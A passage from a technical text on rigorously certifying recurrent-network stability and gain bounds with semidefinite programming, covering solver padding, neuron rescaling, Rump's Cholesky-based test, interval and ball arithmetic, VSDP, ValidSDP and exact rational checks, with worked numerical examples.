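x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 100x₂,  x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

The system is stable, but κ has to be above 10,000. The diagonal matrix P with entries 1 and 30,000 works, and the smallest eigenvalue of P − AᵀPA is then 0.55. That is only 0.00002 times the largest eigenvalue of P.

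If we measure x₂ in units a hundred times smaller, the coefficient 100 becomes 1, and the same certificate becomes the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 3. The smallest eigenvalue of the new P − AᵀPA is 0.44, which is 15% of the largest eigenvalue of the new P. The system and the proof are the same, but the margin relative to P is about eight thousand times larger.

For a network, the user can rescale the neurons too. Let D and G be diagonal matrices with positive entries, and write x = Dx̂ for the states and v = Gv̂, w = Gŵ for the inputs and outputs of the activations. The slope condition survives because each output and its input change by the same factor. The weights become D⁻¹AD, D⁻¹BG and G⁻¹CD, the certificate becomes DPD and GΛG, and the stability matrix becomes

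```
| D  0 |  S(P, Λ)  | D  0 |
| 0  G |           | 0  G |
```

This matrix is positive definite exactly when S is, so rescaling does not change which networks pass. If the entries of D and G are powers of two, converting the weights and the certificate changes only the floating-point exponents and adds no rounding error, unless a number overflows or underflows.

One way to choose D with little computation is to solve once, read the diagonal of P, and set each entry of D to the power of two nearest to 1/√Pᵢᵢ. In the example this gives 1 and 1/128, which turns the entry 30,000 into 1.8. The user then solves again with the new weights.

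### Choosing the padding

Padding means asking the solver for S(P, Λ) ⪰ εI in place of S(P, Λ) ⪰ 0. (From here on, ε is the padding and τ is the solver's tolerance, which the stopping rule above called ε.) The solver then returns P and Λ with

S(P, Λ) = εI + Z + R,

where Z is positive semidefinite and R is the residual. If no entry of R exceeds r and S is an N × N matrix, the smallest eigenvalue of S is at least ε − Nr. The padding should therefore be larger than Nr, with something to spare.

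For the 100 × 100 matrix of the earlier example, with τ = 10⁻⁸ and I ⪯ P ⪯ 100I, r is about 10⁻⁶ and Nr about 10⁻⁴, so ε = 10⁻³ leaves a tenfold margin. This assumes that MOSEK reached the 10⁻⁸ tolerance. By default, MOSEK loosens its tolerances by a factor of 1000 when a run stalls. In that case r may be 10⁻³ and Nr 0.1, and the padding no longer covers the error.

The bound Nr is usually pessimistic, because R reaches that size only if all its entries are as large as allowed and their signs line up. This hardly matters in inequality form, because the test on S decides whether the candidate is valid, and nobody has to prove that ε was large enough. If ε is too small, the problem has to be solved once more with a larger value.

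Too much padding can make the problem infeasible, because the network limits the margin. If A or A + BC, the two extreme linear systems, has an eigenvalue of size q, substituting its eigenvector into S shows that the margin is at most (ρ² − q²)κ. For q = 0.999, ρ = 1 and κ = 100, this limit is 0.2, two hundred times the padding of 10⁻³. With a first-order solver that stops at 10⁻⁴, Nr is about 1, which exceeds the limit, so no feasible padding can cover the worst-case error. This affects recurrent networks that have to hold information for thousands of steps, since their eigenvalues must be close to 1. For these networks, a solver with a loose tolerance may still return a valid candidate, but this isn't guaranteed.

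Roux expects control programs to leave enough margin, because engineers design them to tolerate small errors. His benchmarks include a controller with an eigenvalue of magnitude 0.999, and its invariant passed his soundness check.

Möhlmann and Theel (2015), in *Breaking Dense Structures*, look for Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems, which switch between several modes with different dynamics. They mention the practice of adding "gaps" to the constraints to guard against solver inaccuracy, which sometimes leaves no solution. Their method makes this problem worse because it splits a large system into cycles of modes and replaces the solution set of each cycle with combinations of a few computed solutions. Each step therefore shrinks the set twice, once through the gap and once through the replacement. Part of their remedy is to restructure the system so that fewer of these steps are needed.

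A network may still be stable when the solver reports that its padded problem is infeasible. The result suggests only that no certificate within the chosen κ has a margin of ε. Rescaling, raising κ and tightening the solver's tolerance are better responses than removing the padding.

### Roux's rule for the equality form

In equality form, the padding must also cover the small correction E that would make the returned matrix Q satisfy its equations. E is not computed, but Roux bounds it by dividing each coefficient's error equally among the entries of Q that contribute to that coefficient. In the earlier sum-of-squares example, q₃₃ = 3.00000001 made the coefficient of x₁²x₂² too large by 10⁻⁸. That coefficient is the sum of q₃₃ and the two copies of q₁₂, so subtracting a third of 10⁻⁸ from each of these three entries corrects it. In general, if every coefficient is right to within δ, some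 E with entries no larger than δ in absolute value corrects them all.

If Q has s rows, adding such an E can lower its eigenvalues by at most sδ. So if Q − sδI ⪰ 0, then Q + E ⪰ 0 for every such E, including the one that satisfies the equations. In the example, s = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁸, and the smallest eigenvalue of Q is about 0.65, roughly twenty million times sδ.

Roux illustrates the rule geometrically. The positive semidefinite matrices form a cone, and the matrices that satisfy the equations form a flat sheet. The solver returns a point inside the cone and slightly off the sheet. A ball of radius δ around that point reaches the sheet. If the whole ball lies inside the cone, some point of the sheet does too, and the polynomial is a sum of squares. If the point is too close to the surface of the cone, part of the ball lies outside the cone and the test is inconclusive, even though a valid matrix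 may exist nearby.

To keep the ball inside the cone, Roux asks the solver for a matrix Q that satisfies the stricter constraint Q − sδI ⪰ 0. The value of δ depends on the Q that the solver returns, but the stopping rule limits δ in advance. The user can therefore use that limit in the constraint, solve, and then recompute δ from the returned matrix. Roux recomputes δ rather than trust the solver's reported value, which is itself computed in floating point.

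For matrices of up to 1000 rows, with entries around 1 and δ around 10⁻⁸, the padding sδ is at most about 10⁻⁵. The Cholesky test that later proves positive definiteness needs an allowance for its own rounding errors, and Roux puts that allowance below 10⁻¹⁰. Padding that covers the solver's error is therefore also enough to cover the test's rounding errors.

### Backing off from the optimum

Users often want the best certificate, such as the one with the fastest decay rate or the smallest gain, but the best certificate never has a margin. If S were positive definite at the smallest possible ρ, it would stay positive definite at a slightly smaller ρ, so the original ρ would not be the smallest. Roux notes the same effect in sum-of-squares problems, where an objective function tends to push Q to the boundary of the cone.

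The one-state network with b = 0.4 and p = 1 shows how much margin each decay rate leaves. Its stability matrix is

```
S = |  ρ² − 0.25   −0.2 − λ  |
    |  −0.2 − λ    2λ − 0.16 |
```

The four entries sum to ρ² − 0.81 for every λ, so the margin is at most (ρ² − 0.81)/2. Choosing λ = (ρ² − 0.09)/2 makes the two diagonal entries equal and reaches this limit. The network's true decay rate is 0.9.

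| Certified rate ρ | Best λ | Largest margin | Steps to shrink to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.095 | no guarantee |
| 0.95 | 0.406 | 0.046 | 135 |
| 0.91 | 0.369 | 0.009 | 74 |
| 0.901 | 0.361 | 0.0009 | 67 |
| 0.9001 | 0.360 | 0.00009 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 0.360 | 0 | 66 |

At ρ = 0.9, the matrix is positive semidefinite only for λ = 0.36, where its smallest eigenvalue is zero. At ρ = 0.8998 and λ = 0.35982, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.00018, but adding 0.00009 to all four entries raises it to zero. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can therefore report a decay rate of 0.8998, which is faster than the network converges.

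The remedy is to solve twice. The first solve finds the best rate. In general this means trying one value of ρ at a time, because S contains the product of ρ² and P, so the problem is a linear matrix inequality only when ρ is fixed. The second solve fixes ρ at a slightly larger value and finds the largest t for which S(P, Λ) ⪰ tI, keeping P between its two limits. Without the upper limit on P, t could grow without bound. The second solution is also on a boundary, that of S ⪰ tI, but there S has margin t. The solver's residual reduces this margin slightly, which does no harm if t is several times Nr.

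The second pass is better than reporting a larger ρ with the old P and Λ. Raising ρ adds a multiple of P to the upper left block of S but doesn't change the block for the activation outputs. If S is nearly singular in the activation-output block, a larger ρ doesn't help until the solver chooses new values of P and Λ.

In the one-state network, the margin is about 0.9 times the amount by which the user raises ρ above its optimum of 0.9. Raising ρ to 0.9001 gives a margin of 0.00009, which is thousands of times larger than an interior-point solver's error. The guaranteed time for the state to shrink to a thousandth of its initial size is still 66 steps. Raising ρ to 0.91 adds eight steps and gives a margin large enough even for a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The range of valid λ grows faster than the margin. At ρ = 0.9001, any λ between about 0.3502 and 0.3702 is valid, so the user can round it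 to two decimals.

The margin gained by loosening ρ differs for other networks, and the second solve measures it. A sensible procedure is to start by loosening ρ by one part in ten thousand and to double that amount until t is at least ten times Nr.

The square of a gain bound normally enters the inequality linearly, so one solve finds the smallest bound. The user can then raise that bound by 0.1% and solve again for the largest margin. The extra 0.1% would make little difference compared with the 1% gap in Hamelbeck and Schiffer's bound.

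### Safeguards in a layer-by-layer method

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build several of these precautions into a method for a related problem, bounding the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network over a chosen ball of inputs. This constant is the largest factor by which the network can amplify the difference between two inputs in that ball. As in the stability problem, the slope condition leads to a linear matrix inequality with one diagonal multiplier matrix Λᵢ for each layer.

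The matrix for the whole network is large, but its nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and next to it. It is positive definite exactly when the smaller matrices T₁, T₂, …, one per layer, are all positive definite. Each of these depends on the one before. The method goes through the network once and chooses each Λᵢ by solving a small SDP, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the depth.

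The method also computes the range of each neuron's input over the ball, which narrows the slopes the neuron can have. A ReLU neuron whose input stays positive has slope exactly 1, so its output w equals its input v. Its multiplier term in the inequality is then λ(w − v)², which is never negative, so raising λ never breaks the inequality. Xu and Sivaranjani found that solvers can return extremely large multipliers for such neurons, and that the mismatch in scale causes numerical trouble in later layers. They leave these neurons out of the small SDP and afterwards set each one's multiplier to a moderately large multiple of the other neurons' average. They also cap every multiplier.

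The algorithm computes Tᵢ from the capped multipliers and tests whether it is positive definite. The test should come after the cap because the cap changes the multipliers. If the test fails, the algorithm falls back on a simpler method. The most accurate variant, which gives each neuron its own multiplier, in that case uses either a version with a single multiplier λᵢ for the whole layer or a closed-form formula for λᵢ, whichever gives the better objective value in the small SDP. If the single-multiplier version also fails its test, the algorithm uses the formula.

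The formula is λᵢ = 2/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the weights and the previous Tᵢ₋₁. The smallest eigenvalue of Tᵢ is then at least λᵢ − λᵢ²σ/4, which equals λᵢ/2. Any λᵢ between 0 and 4/σ would keep Tᵢ positive definite, so the choice stays valid even if the computed σ is almost a factor of two too small. For the choice of λᵢ, this is good support for Xu and Sivaranjani's statement that the closed form "does not suffer numerical issues". However, the method then computes Tᵢ in floating point from the inverse of Tᵢ₋₁, and the error carries into every later layer and the final bound.

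The test has the same weakness. In the paper's listed algorithms, it checks only that the computed matrix is positive definite, and the paper's description gives no bound on the rounding errors in the matrix or in the test. The test catches the more common failure, a candidate that misses the condition by the solver's tolerance, but it isn't a proof. If Tᵢ₋₁ is nearly singular, its inverse magnifies the rounding errors, and the computed Tᵢ may be positive definite when the true one is not.

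The method computes the final bound as the smallest one the chosen multipliers allow. The full matrix has a zero eigenvalue at that value, so a rounding error could make the reported bound slightly too small. The slopes also need care because they depend on computed ranges. If a neuron's true range extends just below zero but the computed range stops just above it, the method wrongly treats the neuron as linear. Rounding the ranges outward would prevent this.

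A user who wants a proof can keep the multipliers and discard the computed Tᵢ. The user can then round the slopes outward, raise the bound by, say, one part in a million, assemble the full matrix, and test it once with error-bounded arithmetic. Because of the zero blocks, the amount of computation in that test is proportional to the depth of the network.

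## Proving the inequality with error-bounded floating-point arithmetic

The weights and the entries of P and Λ are floating-point numbers, which are exact fractions, so they define one exact matrix S. The task is to prove that S is positive definite. Double precision is enough if the calculation also bounds every rounding error. If the candidate has a reasonable margin, these bounds are tiny compared with that margin.

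### Why the usual checks are not proofs

The eigenvalues of S that a library routine computes are good evidence for the inequality but don't prove it, because they contain rounding errors. For a good routine, the error is a modest multiple of 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue, but the routine doesn't return the multiple. A computed smallest eigenvalue of 10⁻³ therefore leaves little doubt, but it proves the inequality only if the error is shown to be smaller than 10⁻³.

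Cholesky factorisation is a faster test. It tries to write a symmetric matrix M as RᵀR, where R is upper triangular. For a 2 × 2 matrix the steps are

```
r₁₁ = √m₁₁      r₁₂ = m₁₂ / r₁₁      r₂₂ = √(m₂₂ − r₁₂²)
```

In exact arithmetic, every number under a square root is positive exactly when M is positive definite. With rounding, the factorisation can succeed on a matrix that has a negative eigenvalue, as Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023), in *ValidSDP*, point out. One can see it happen on an imaginary machine that keeps three decimal digits. Take

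```
M = |  5    5    |
    |  5    4.98 |
```

The matrix M with rows (5, 5) and (5, 4.98) has determinant 24.9 − 25 = −0.1, so it has a negative eigenvalue, about −0.01. Cholesky factorisation still succeeds on M when each result is rounded to three digits. It computes √5 as 2.24, 5/2.24 as 2.23, and 2.23² as 4.97, so the last square root is taken of 4.98 − 4.97 = 0.01, which is positive. Double precision can fail in the same way, through rounding in the sixteenth digit.

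YALMIP's check for sum-of-squares programs resembles Roux's rule for the equality form, but Roux considers the check unsound because it runs in floating-point arithmetic without accounting for rounding errors.

### The procedure

The remedy is to make the matrix slightly worse before factorising it, by an amount that covers all the errors.

1. Read the weights and the candidate from their binary files, without going through printed decimals.
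2. Copy the upper half of P onto the lower half, and set the off-diagonal entries of Λ to zero.
3. Compute S in interval arithmetic. This gives a symmetric matrix Ŝ and a radius r such that every entry of the exact S lies within r of the same entry of Ŝ.
4. Subtract Nr from every diagonal entry of Ŝ, where N is the number of rows, and round the results down. Call the new matrix M.
5. Compute the constant c given below, rounding up. Subtract it from the diagonal of M, rounding down, and run an ordinary floating-point Cholesky factorisation. If every number under a square root is positive, S is positive definite.
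6. Repeat step 5 with P in place of M.

Step 1 matters because a weight of 0.4 is stored in single precision as 0.4000000059604645, so a proof for 0.4 would apply to a slightly different network.

Step 6 is necessary because S can be positive definite when P is not. For example, the unstable system x⁺ = 2x with p = −1 gives p − 4p = 3, which is positive. The entries of Λ do not need a separate positivity test. If P and S are both positive definite, the lower right block of S, 2Λ − BᵀPB, has a positive diagonal. The diagonal entries of BᵀPB are nonnegative, so every λᵢ is positive.

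Interval arithmetic, used in step 3, replaces each number with an interval that contains it. Jansson, Chaykin and Keil define the result of an interval operation as the smallest interval that contains every possible outcome, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*. For example, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. The computer must round the lower end down and the upper end up, and processors have a rounding setting for each direction.

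Doing this one entry at a time would be slow for matrices, so a program can instead enclose a product such as PA by running ordinary matrix multiplication twice, once with every operation rounding down and once rounding up. The exact product lies between the two results, provided that the matrix library applies the rounding setting in all its threads and uses the textbook row-by-column method. Otherwise the program can multiply once and use a standard error bound. If each entry is a sum of n products, its error is at most nu/(1 − nu) times the corresponding entry of |P||A|, barring underflow. Here |P| and |A| are P and A with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and u = 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1·10⁻¹⁶ is the largest relative error of one operation in double precision.

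In the one-state network with p = 1 and λ = 0.55, r is about 10⁻¹⁶. For a network with 50 states and 50 activations, computing AᵀPA takes two matrix products. If the entries of |A|ᵀ|P||A| are around a thousand, r is about 10⁻¹¹ and Nr is about 10⁻⁹.

Step 4 accounts for the error in Ŝ just as padding accounts for the solver's residual, so if M is positive definite, S is too. When the radii vary widely, one can subtract their largest row sum instead of Nr, which is equally valid and never subtracts more.

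In equality form, the check finishes with the same steps, using the solver's Q in place of Ŝ and a bound δ on the coefficient errors in place of r. The user must also check that every monomial of the polynomial appears among the products of entries of z, because no change to Q could correct for a missing one.

### Rump's theorem

Step 5 relies on a theorem by Siegfried Rump, a specialist in rigorous numerical computation. Roux states it as follows. Let M be a symmetric N × N matrix and tr(M) the sum of its diagonal entries. Let η = 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ be the largest error that double precision makes on numbers too small for its normal format, and let

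```
c = (N + 1)u / (1 − (N + 1)u) · tr(M)  +  4N · (2(N + 1) + max Mᵢᵢ) · η
```

If the floating-point Cholesky factorisation of M − cI succeeds, M is positive definite.

The second term is around 10⁻³²² for a small matrix and is negligible in practice. For the one-state network, N = 2 and the trace is 0.75 + 0.94 = 1.69, so c is 3 × 1.1·10⁻¹⁶ × 1.69, or about 6·10⁻¹⁶. The margin is 0.089, more than a hundred trillion times as large. For N = 1000 with diagonal entries near 1, c is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the diagonal entries in the 100 × 100 example average 250, c is about 3·10⁻¹⁰, and the padding of 10⁻³ is several hundred thousand times larger than c + Nr.

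The proof starts from the fact that RᵀR is positive semidefinite for any real matrix R, however inaccurate, because xᵀRᵀRx = ‖Rx‖². Suppose the factorisation of M − cI succeeds and returns R. Rounding makes RᵀR miss its target by some error matrix Δ:

M − cI + Δ = RᵀR ⪰ 0.

The smallest eigenvalue of M is therefore at least c minus the size of Δ. The remaining step is to show that the size of Δ is less than c.

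Each entry of Δ collects the rounding errors from at most N + 1 operations. With g = (N + 1)u/(1 − (N + 1)u), the standard error analysis gives

|Δᵢⱼ| ≤ g‖rᵢ‖‖rⱼ‖,

where rᵢ is column i of R. The squared length of rᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of RᵀR, which is at most Mᵢᵢ − c + g‖rᵢ‖². Solving for the length gives ‖rᵢ‖² ≤ (Mᵢᵢ − c)/(1 − g). A matrix whose entries satisfy |Δᵢⱼ| ≤ g‖rᵢ‖‖rⱼ‖ has size at most g times the sum of the ‖rᵢ‖². The size of Δ is thus at most g/(1 − g) times the trace of M − cI, which is less than

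(N + 1)u / (1 − 2(N + 1)u) · tr(M).

This is the main term of c in Roux's paper on polynomial positivity. The thesis version above has a slightly better denominator, which requires a finer error analysis. At N = 1000 the two versions differ by one part in 10¹³. The η term accounts for products too small for the relative error bound to apply.

On the three-digit machine, u is 0.005 and c is 0.152. Subtracting c from the diagonal of the bad matrix and rounding down gives 4.84 and 4.82. The machine then computes √4.84 = 2.2, 5/2.2 = 2.27 and 2.27² = 5.15. The last step needs the square root of 4.82 − 5.15 = −0.33, so the factorisation correctly fails.

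The test can fail even when every eigenvalue of S is positive, because the smallest may be too small for the allowances. This is rare after sensible padding unless the entries of S vary enormously in size. Because c depends on the trace, one neuron with a multiplier of 10⁹ would raise c to about 10⁻⁵ for the whole 100 × 100 matrix. The program can avoid this by rescaling M with powers of two, as in the earlier rescaling of neurons, so that every diagonal entry lies between 1 and 4.

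### What the check costs

The whole check takes less than a hundredth as many operations as one step of the interior-point solver that produced the candidate. Factorising a 100 × 100 matrix takes about a third of a million operations, and the interval products in step 3 take a few million. The solver has 1,325 unknowns, so at each step it must factorise a 1,325 × 1,325 matrix, which takes nearly 800 million operations.

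Proving the inequality symbolically scales far worse than proving it with floating-point arithmetic. Roux used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to try to prove that the state of a control program with three state variables never leaves a given ellipsoid. Z3 ran for a few days without reaching a conclusion. Roux's prototype, which finds a certificate with an SDP solver and validates it with Rump's test, proved the same property in a fraction of a second.

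### Certificates that carry a number

A stability certificate either holds or fails, but a gain certificate also includes a bound on the gain, and the solver's bound can be slightly too small to be valid. The simplest remedy is to back off from the optimum with a second solve, as described earlier, and then run the steps above. One can also correct the solver's first answer.

On positive states, the one-state network with b = 0.4 is x⁺ = 0.9x. Add an input d, so that x⁺ = 0.9x + d, and look for the smallest g such that, starting from x = 0, the sum of all the x² is at most g times the sum of all the d². The true answer is g = 100, since a constant input eventually drives the state to ten times the input. With V = px², it is enough that

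px² − p(0.9x + d)² − x² + gd² ≥ 0 for all x and d.

When one adds this up over time, the V terms cancel except for the last, which is −V of the final state and so never positive. What remains is the claim about the sums. In matrix form the condition is

```
G(p, g) = |  0.19p − 1   −0.9p  |  ⪰ 0
          |  −0.9p        g − p |
```

At the optimum, p = 10 and g = 100, and G has determinant 0.9 × 90 − 81 = 0. Suppose the solver returns p = 10 and g = 99.9999999. The smallest eigenvalue of G is then about −10⁻⁹. A check with tolerance 10⁻⁸ accepts this, but the reported bound is false.

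One way to correct it is to move the candidate until it satisfies the inequality. To do this, the algorithm of Jansson and colleagues computes a rigorous lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. If the bound is negative, the algorithm tightens the constraint by twice the violation and calls the solver again. If the new candidate also fails, it tightens the constraint further, by four times the new violation, then by eight times, and so on. It stops when a candidate passes, when the solver reports that the tightened problem is infeasible, or when it reaches a preset number of rounds.

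A user who already has a valid candidate with a margin can mix it with the failed candidate instead of solving again. G is affine in p and g, so mixing two candidates mixes their matrices in the same proportions. For instance, p = 20 and g = 200 give a G with smallest eigenvalue 0.99. Mixing in a fraction 10⁻⁸ of this candidate adds about 10⁻⁸ to the smallest eigenvalue, which more than cancels the violation. The corrected bound is g = 100.0000009.

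One can also leave the candidate alone and add the violation to the bound. If the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least −h, the expression above is at least −h(x² + d²) instead of zero. Adding up over time gives

Σx² ≤ gΣd² + h(Σx² + Σd²).

Suppose a cruder argument has already shown that Σx² is at most 10,000 times Σd². With h = 10⁻⁹, the correction is then about 10⁻⁵, and the proved bound is about 100.00001. This example doesn't need the crude bound, because moving hΣx² to the left side and dividing by 1 − h gives g of about 100.0000001.

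The general version by Jansson and colleagues works for any SDP. It concerns the minimum of ⟨C, X⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices X that satisfy linear equations ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ. In the gain example, X is the sum over time of the matrices with entries x², xd and d². For any numbers yᵢ, let D = C − ΣyᵢAᵢ. Then every admissible X satisfies

⟨C, X⟩ = Σbᵢyᵢ + ⟨D, X⟩.

If D is positive semidefinite, the last term is never negative, so Σbᵢyᵢ is a lower bound on the minimum. If the smallest eigenvalue of D is only known to be at least −h, but no eigenvalue of X exceeds x̄, the last term is at least −N·h·x̄ and the lower bound becomes Σbᵢyᵢ − N·h·x̄. The numbers yᵢ don't have to satisfy any constraint exactly, so the solver's output can be used as is.

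A larger x̄ weakens the bound. With h = 10⁻⁹ and N = 100, a limit of x̄ = 1000 reduces the bound by 0.0001, but a limit of 10¹⁰ reduces it by 1000. Jansson and colleagues recommend treating an unreasonably large x̄ as infinite and using the tightened problem instead. Their method also accepts intervals as data, so a single calculation covers every problem whose data lie in those intervals.

### VSDP

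The software package VSDP carries out these corrections automatically. According to the *VSDP 2020 manual* (Jansson, 2022), it runs in Matlab or its free counterpart Octave, needs Rump's interval toolbox INTLAB, and works with eight solvers, including MOSEK, SDPT3 and SeDuMi. One of these solvers finds an approximate solution to the user's problem, and VSDP then computes rigorous lower and upper bounds on the optimal value. VSDP can also prove that a problem has no solution.

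The upper bound on the minimum of ⟨C, X⟩ requires a matrix that satisfies the equations exactly, which a floating-point matrix rarely does. Jansson and colleagues therefore look for an interval matrix that contains a solution of the equations and in which every symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite. To keep X away from the boundary of the semidefinite cone, they first solve the problem with the stricter constraint X ⪰ εI.

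One can find such an interval matrix by solving the equations in interval arithmetic. In the earlier sum-of-squares example with Roux's polynomial, the only equation that involves more than one entry of Q is q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1. If the solver returns q₁₂ = −1.99999999 and q₃₃ = 3, we can keep q₁₂ and compute q₃₃ = −1 − 2q₁₂ in interval arithmetic. This gives an interval around 2.99999998 that contains the exact solution and has a width of about 10⁻¹⁵, so the radius for Rump's test is also about 10⁻¹⁵. Roux's rule avoids solving the equations but has to allow for every correction of up to 10⁻⁸, so it needs more margin. For large problems, solving the equations in interval arithmetic takes much more work than bounding their error.

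Jansson's manual illustrates VSDP's output with a small linear program whose exact optimum is 8. SDPT3 returned 8.000000025993693 for the minimisation problem and 7.999999987362061 for its dual. VSDP proved that the optimum lies between 7.999999987362061 and 8.000000025997927. The upper bound is slightly above the solver's value because the solver's x does not satisfy the equations exactly, so VSDP had to increase one entry by about 2·10⁻¹² to enclose an exact solution.

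An earlier manual, *VSDP* by Härter, Jansson and Lange (2012), uses the same linear program and gives its exact optimum as 12. This must be a misprint, since the exact solution in the manual has an objective value of 2 × 0.25 + 5 × 1.5 = 8, and the rigorous bounds printed there are also just below and just above 8. Rigorous arithmetic doesn't prevent such mistakes. Härter and colleagues similarly note that VSDP controls rounding errors, while idealised models and software bugs remain the user's concern. In tests on 255 problems, they found that the rigorous bounds depend heavily on how good the solver's approximation is. If the solver does badly, VSDP's bounds are poor or missing, which at least warns the user.

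### The same correction with ball arithmetic

Nagerl, Naceur and Berloff (2026), in *Quantifying the remaining search space in analogue optimisation*, use the correction in a setting where x̄ is easy to obtain. They want a lower bound on the energy of a physical system described by N variables, each equal to +1 or −1. Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so they solve an SDP whose minimum is no higher than the true one. The unknown matrix has N + 1 rows and ones on its diagonal, so its trace is exactly N + 1. A violation of size h in the matrix that should be positive semidefinite therefore lowers the bound by exactly (N + 1)h. For N = 1000 and h = 10⁻⁸, that is about 10⁻⁵. The proved interval for the minimum energy is typically about 214 wide at this size, so the correction makes no practical difference.

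The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix K can be bounded without Rump's theorem. The program chooses a number t, which may be negative, and computes an approximate Cholesky factor R of K − tI. It then multiplies out RᵀR and bounds the difference K − tI − RᵀR, including all rounding errors. If the largest absolute row sum of the difference is at most s, then K ⪰ (t − s)I. The bound holds for any matrix R, so the proof doesn't depend on how the factorisation routine works. The method needs one more large matrix multiplication.

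Nagerl and colleagues use Arb, a library for ball arithmetic, for single numbers, and keep matrices in double precision with explicit error bounds. A ball is an interval stored as a midpoint with many digits and a radius with few, so ball arithmetic takes little more computation than ordinary arithmetic at the same precision. They use at least 160 bits in Arb, about 48 decimal digits. In one run with N = 1000, the SDP took 10.9 seconds to set up and solve, and the validation took 0.42 seconds. In a variant with twice as many rows, the times were 30.9 and 4.81 seconds. A stability LMI of the same size has far more unknowns, so validation would take a smaller share of the time.

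For a network with a few dozen neurons, one can do the entire check in ball arithmetic. The program computes S and its Cholesky factor in balls, and if every number under a square root is a ball that contains only positive numbers, S is positive definite. The check needs no theorem about rounding because the balls track the errors. The radii can grow quickly during the factorisation, which often makes the test fail for larger matrices in double precision, but with ball arithmetic one can add digits until it succeeds.

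### ValidSDP

The weak point of Rump's test is the constant c. According to Martin-Dorel and Roux, the proof on paper takes six pages, and a mistake in it or in a program based on it would be hard to notice because the test would still give the right answer for nearly every matrix. They therefore proved the theorem in Coq, a proof assistant in which the user builds a proof from elementary logical steps and a small program, the kernel, checks each one. The Coq version is 5,100 lines long.

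Their ValidSDP library uses the theorem to prove polynomial inequalities automatically. A certificate fits this format because S ⪰ 0 means that a quadratic polynomial in x and w is never negative. For the one-state network with p = 1 and λ = 0.55, the polynomial is 0.75x² − 1.5xw + 0.94w². To show that S has a margin of at least 0.05, the user subtracts 0.05(x² + w²) and asks ValidSDP to prove

0 ≤ 0.7x² − 1.5xw + 0.89w².

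ValidSDP translates the inequality into a list of coefficients and passes it to a program outside Coq, which calls an SDP solver and returns z and Q. A function written in Coq then checks that the monomials match, bounds the coefficient errors and runs Rump's test. Martin-Dorel and Roux have proved that if this function returns "true", the inequality holds for all real numbers. Coq itself evaluates the function, so a wrong answer from the solver or a bug in the outside program can make the proof fail but cannot make Coq accept a false inequality.

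Coq originally had to simulate floating-point arithmetic with integers, and Roux reports that ValidSDP commonly took ten to fifty times as long as the same calculation outside Coq. One inequality in eight variables took 38 seconds instead of one. Since the end of 2019, Coq has been able to use the processor's own floating-point operations, and ValidSDP can use them too. In the 2023 benchmarks, a problem that needs a Q with 91 rows took 83 seconds, including about 17 for the solver and an unverified check. Checking a stability matrix with 100 rows therefore seems feasible, although none of the benchmarks involves a stability matrix.

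### What still has to be trusted

A ValidSDP proof depends on Coq's kernel and on the computer it runs on. If Coq uses the processor's floating-point operations, the proof also depends on the processor rounding as the standard prescribes. The library proves only polynomial inequalities, so the claim that S ≻ 0 and P ≻ 0 imply stability needs a separate proof, which is short and could also be written in Coq.

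Running the six steps in Matlab or Python relies on more software, including the matrix library, the interval toolbox and the compiler. Rump's theorem assumes correctly rounded operations, so it doesn't apply if a compiler setting replaces divisions and square roots with faster approximations. The script should also reject any result where R has an infinite or undefined entry, because these arise from overflow and a test for negative numbers doesn't catch undefined ones.

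A mistake in assembling S is probably a greater danger than any of these. If a script uses C where it should use Cᵀ, or has the wrong sign in front of ΛC, it can prove that some other matrix is positive definite, and interval arithmetic will not reveal the mistake. To detect it, one can choose a few random states x, compute w = φ(Cx) and x⁺ with the network's own code, and compare the quadratic expression built from S with

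ρ²V(x) − V(x⁺) − 2wᵀΛ(Cx − w).

The two should agree up to rounding. One can also run the whole check on a network known to be unstable, such as the one-state network with b = 0.6. The check must reject every candidate for this network, including the one with p = 10⁻⁸ that a solver would accept.

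## Checking with exact rational arithmetic

Exact rational arithmetic has no rounding errors, so a check that uses it needs no bounds on them. Python and Julia, for example, have a fraction type that stores a number as two whole numbers of any length and calculates without rounding. Floating-point numbers are fractions (a whole number times a power of two), so a program can take a candidate in inequality form, assemble S and test it exactly, without changing any of the candidate's values.

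For the one-state network with b = 2/5, p = 1 and λ = 11/20, S has rows (3/4, −3/4) and (−3/4, 47/50), and the determinant of 0.1425 found earlier is exactly 57/400. This proves stability for b = 2/5. Double precision stores 0.4 as 3602879701896397/2⁵³, which is about 2·10⁻¹⁷ larger than 2/5, and the stored λ is also slightly above 11/20. With the stored values, the determinant is a 32-digit whole number divided by 2¹⁰⁶, which is still about 0.1425. Only this second calculation applies to the stored weight. Larger matrices can produce even longer fractions, so the length of the fractions needs attention.

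### Four exact tests

The sum-of-squares matrix from Roux's polynomial, with q₁₂ = −2 and q₃₃ = 3, is small enough to show how the exact tests differ:

```
Q = |  2  −2   1 |
    | −2   5   0 |
    |  1   0   3 |
```

**LDLᵀ elimination** is Cholesky factorisation without the square roots, so every number stays a fraction. The program subtracts multiples of the first row from the rows below to clear the first column, then does the same with the smaller matrix that remains. The diagonal entry it divides by at each stage is the pivot. For Q the pivots are 2, 3 and 13/6, and the elimination amounts to writing

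xᵀQx = 2(x₁ − x₂ + x₃/2)² + 3(x₂ + x₃/3)² + (13/6)x₃².

Anyone can check this identity by expanding it. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when all its pivots are positive. If a pivot is zero, the matrix can be positive semidefinite only if the rest of that row is zero too.

**Fraction-free elimination** first multiplies the matrix by a common denominator so that every entry is a whole number. Each step then replaces each remaining entry with (pivot × entry − pivot-row entry × pivot-column entry), divided by the previous pivot. This division always leaves no remainder. For Q, the first step leaves a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (6, 2) and (2, 5), and the second gives (6 × 5 − 2 × 2)/2 = 13.

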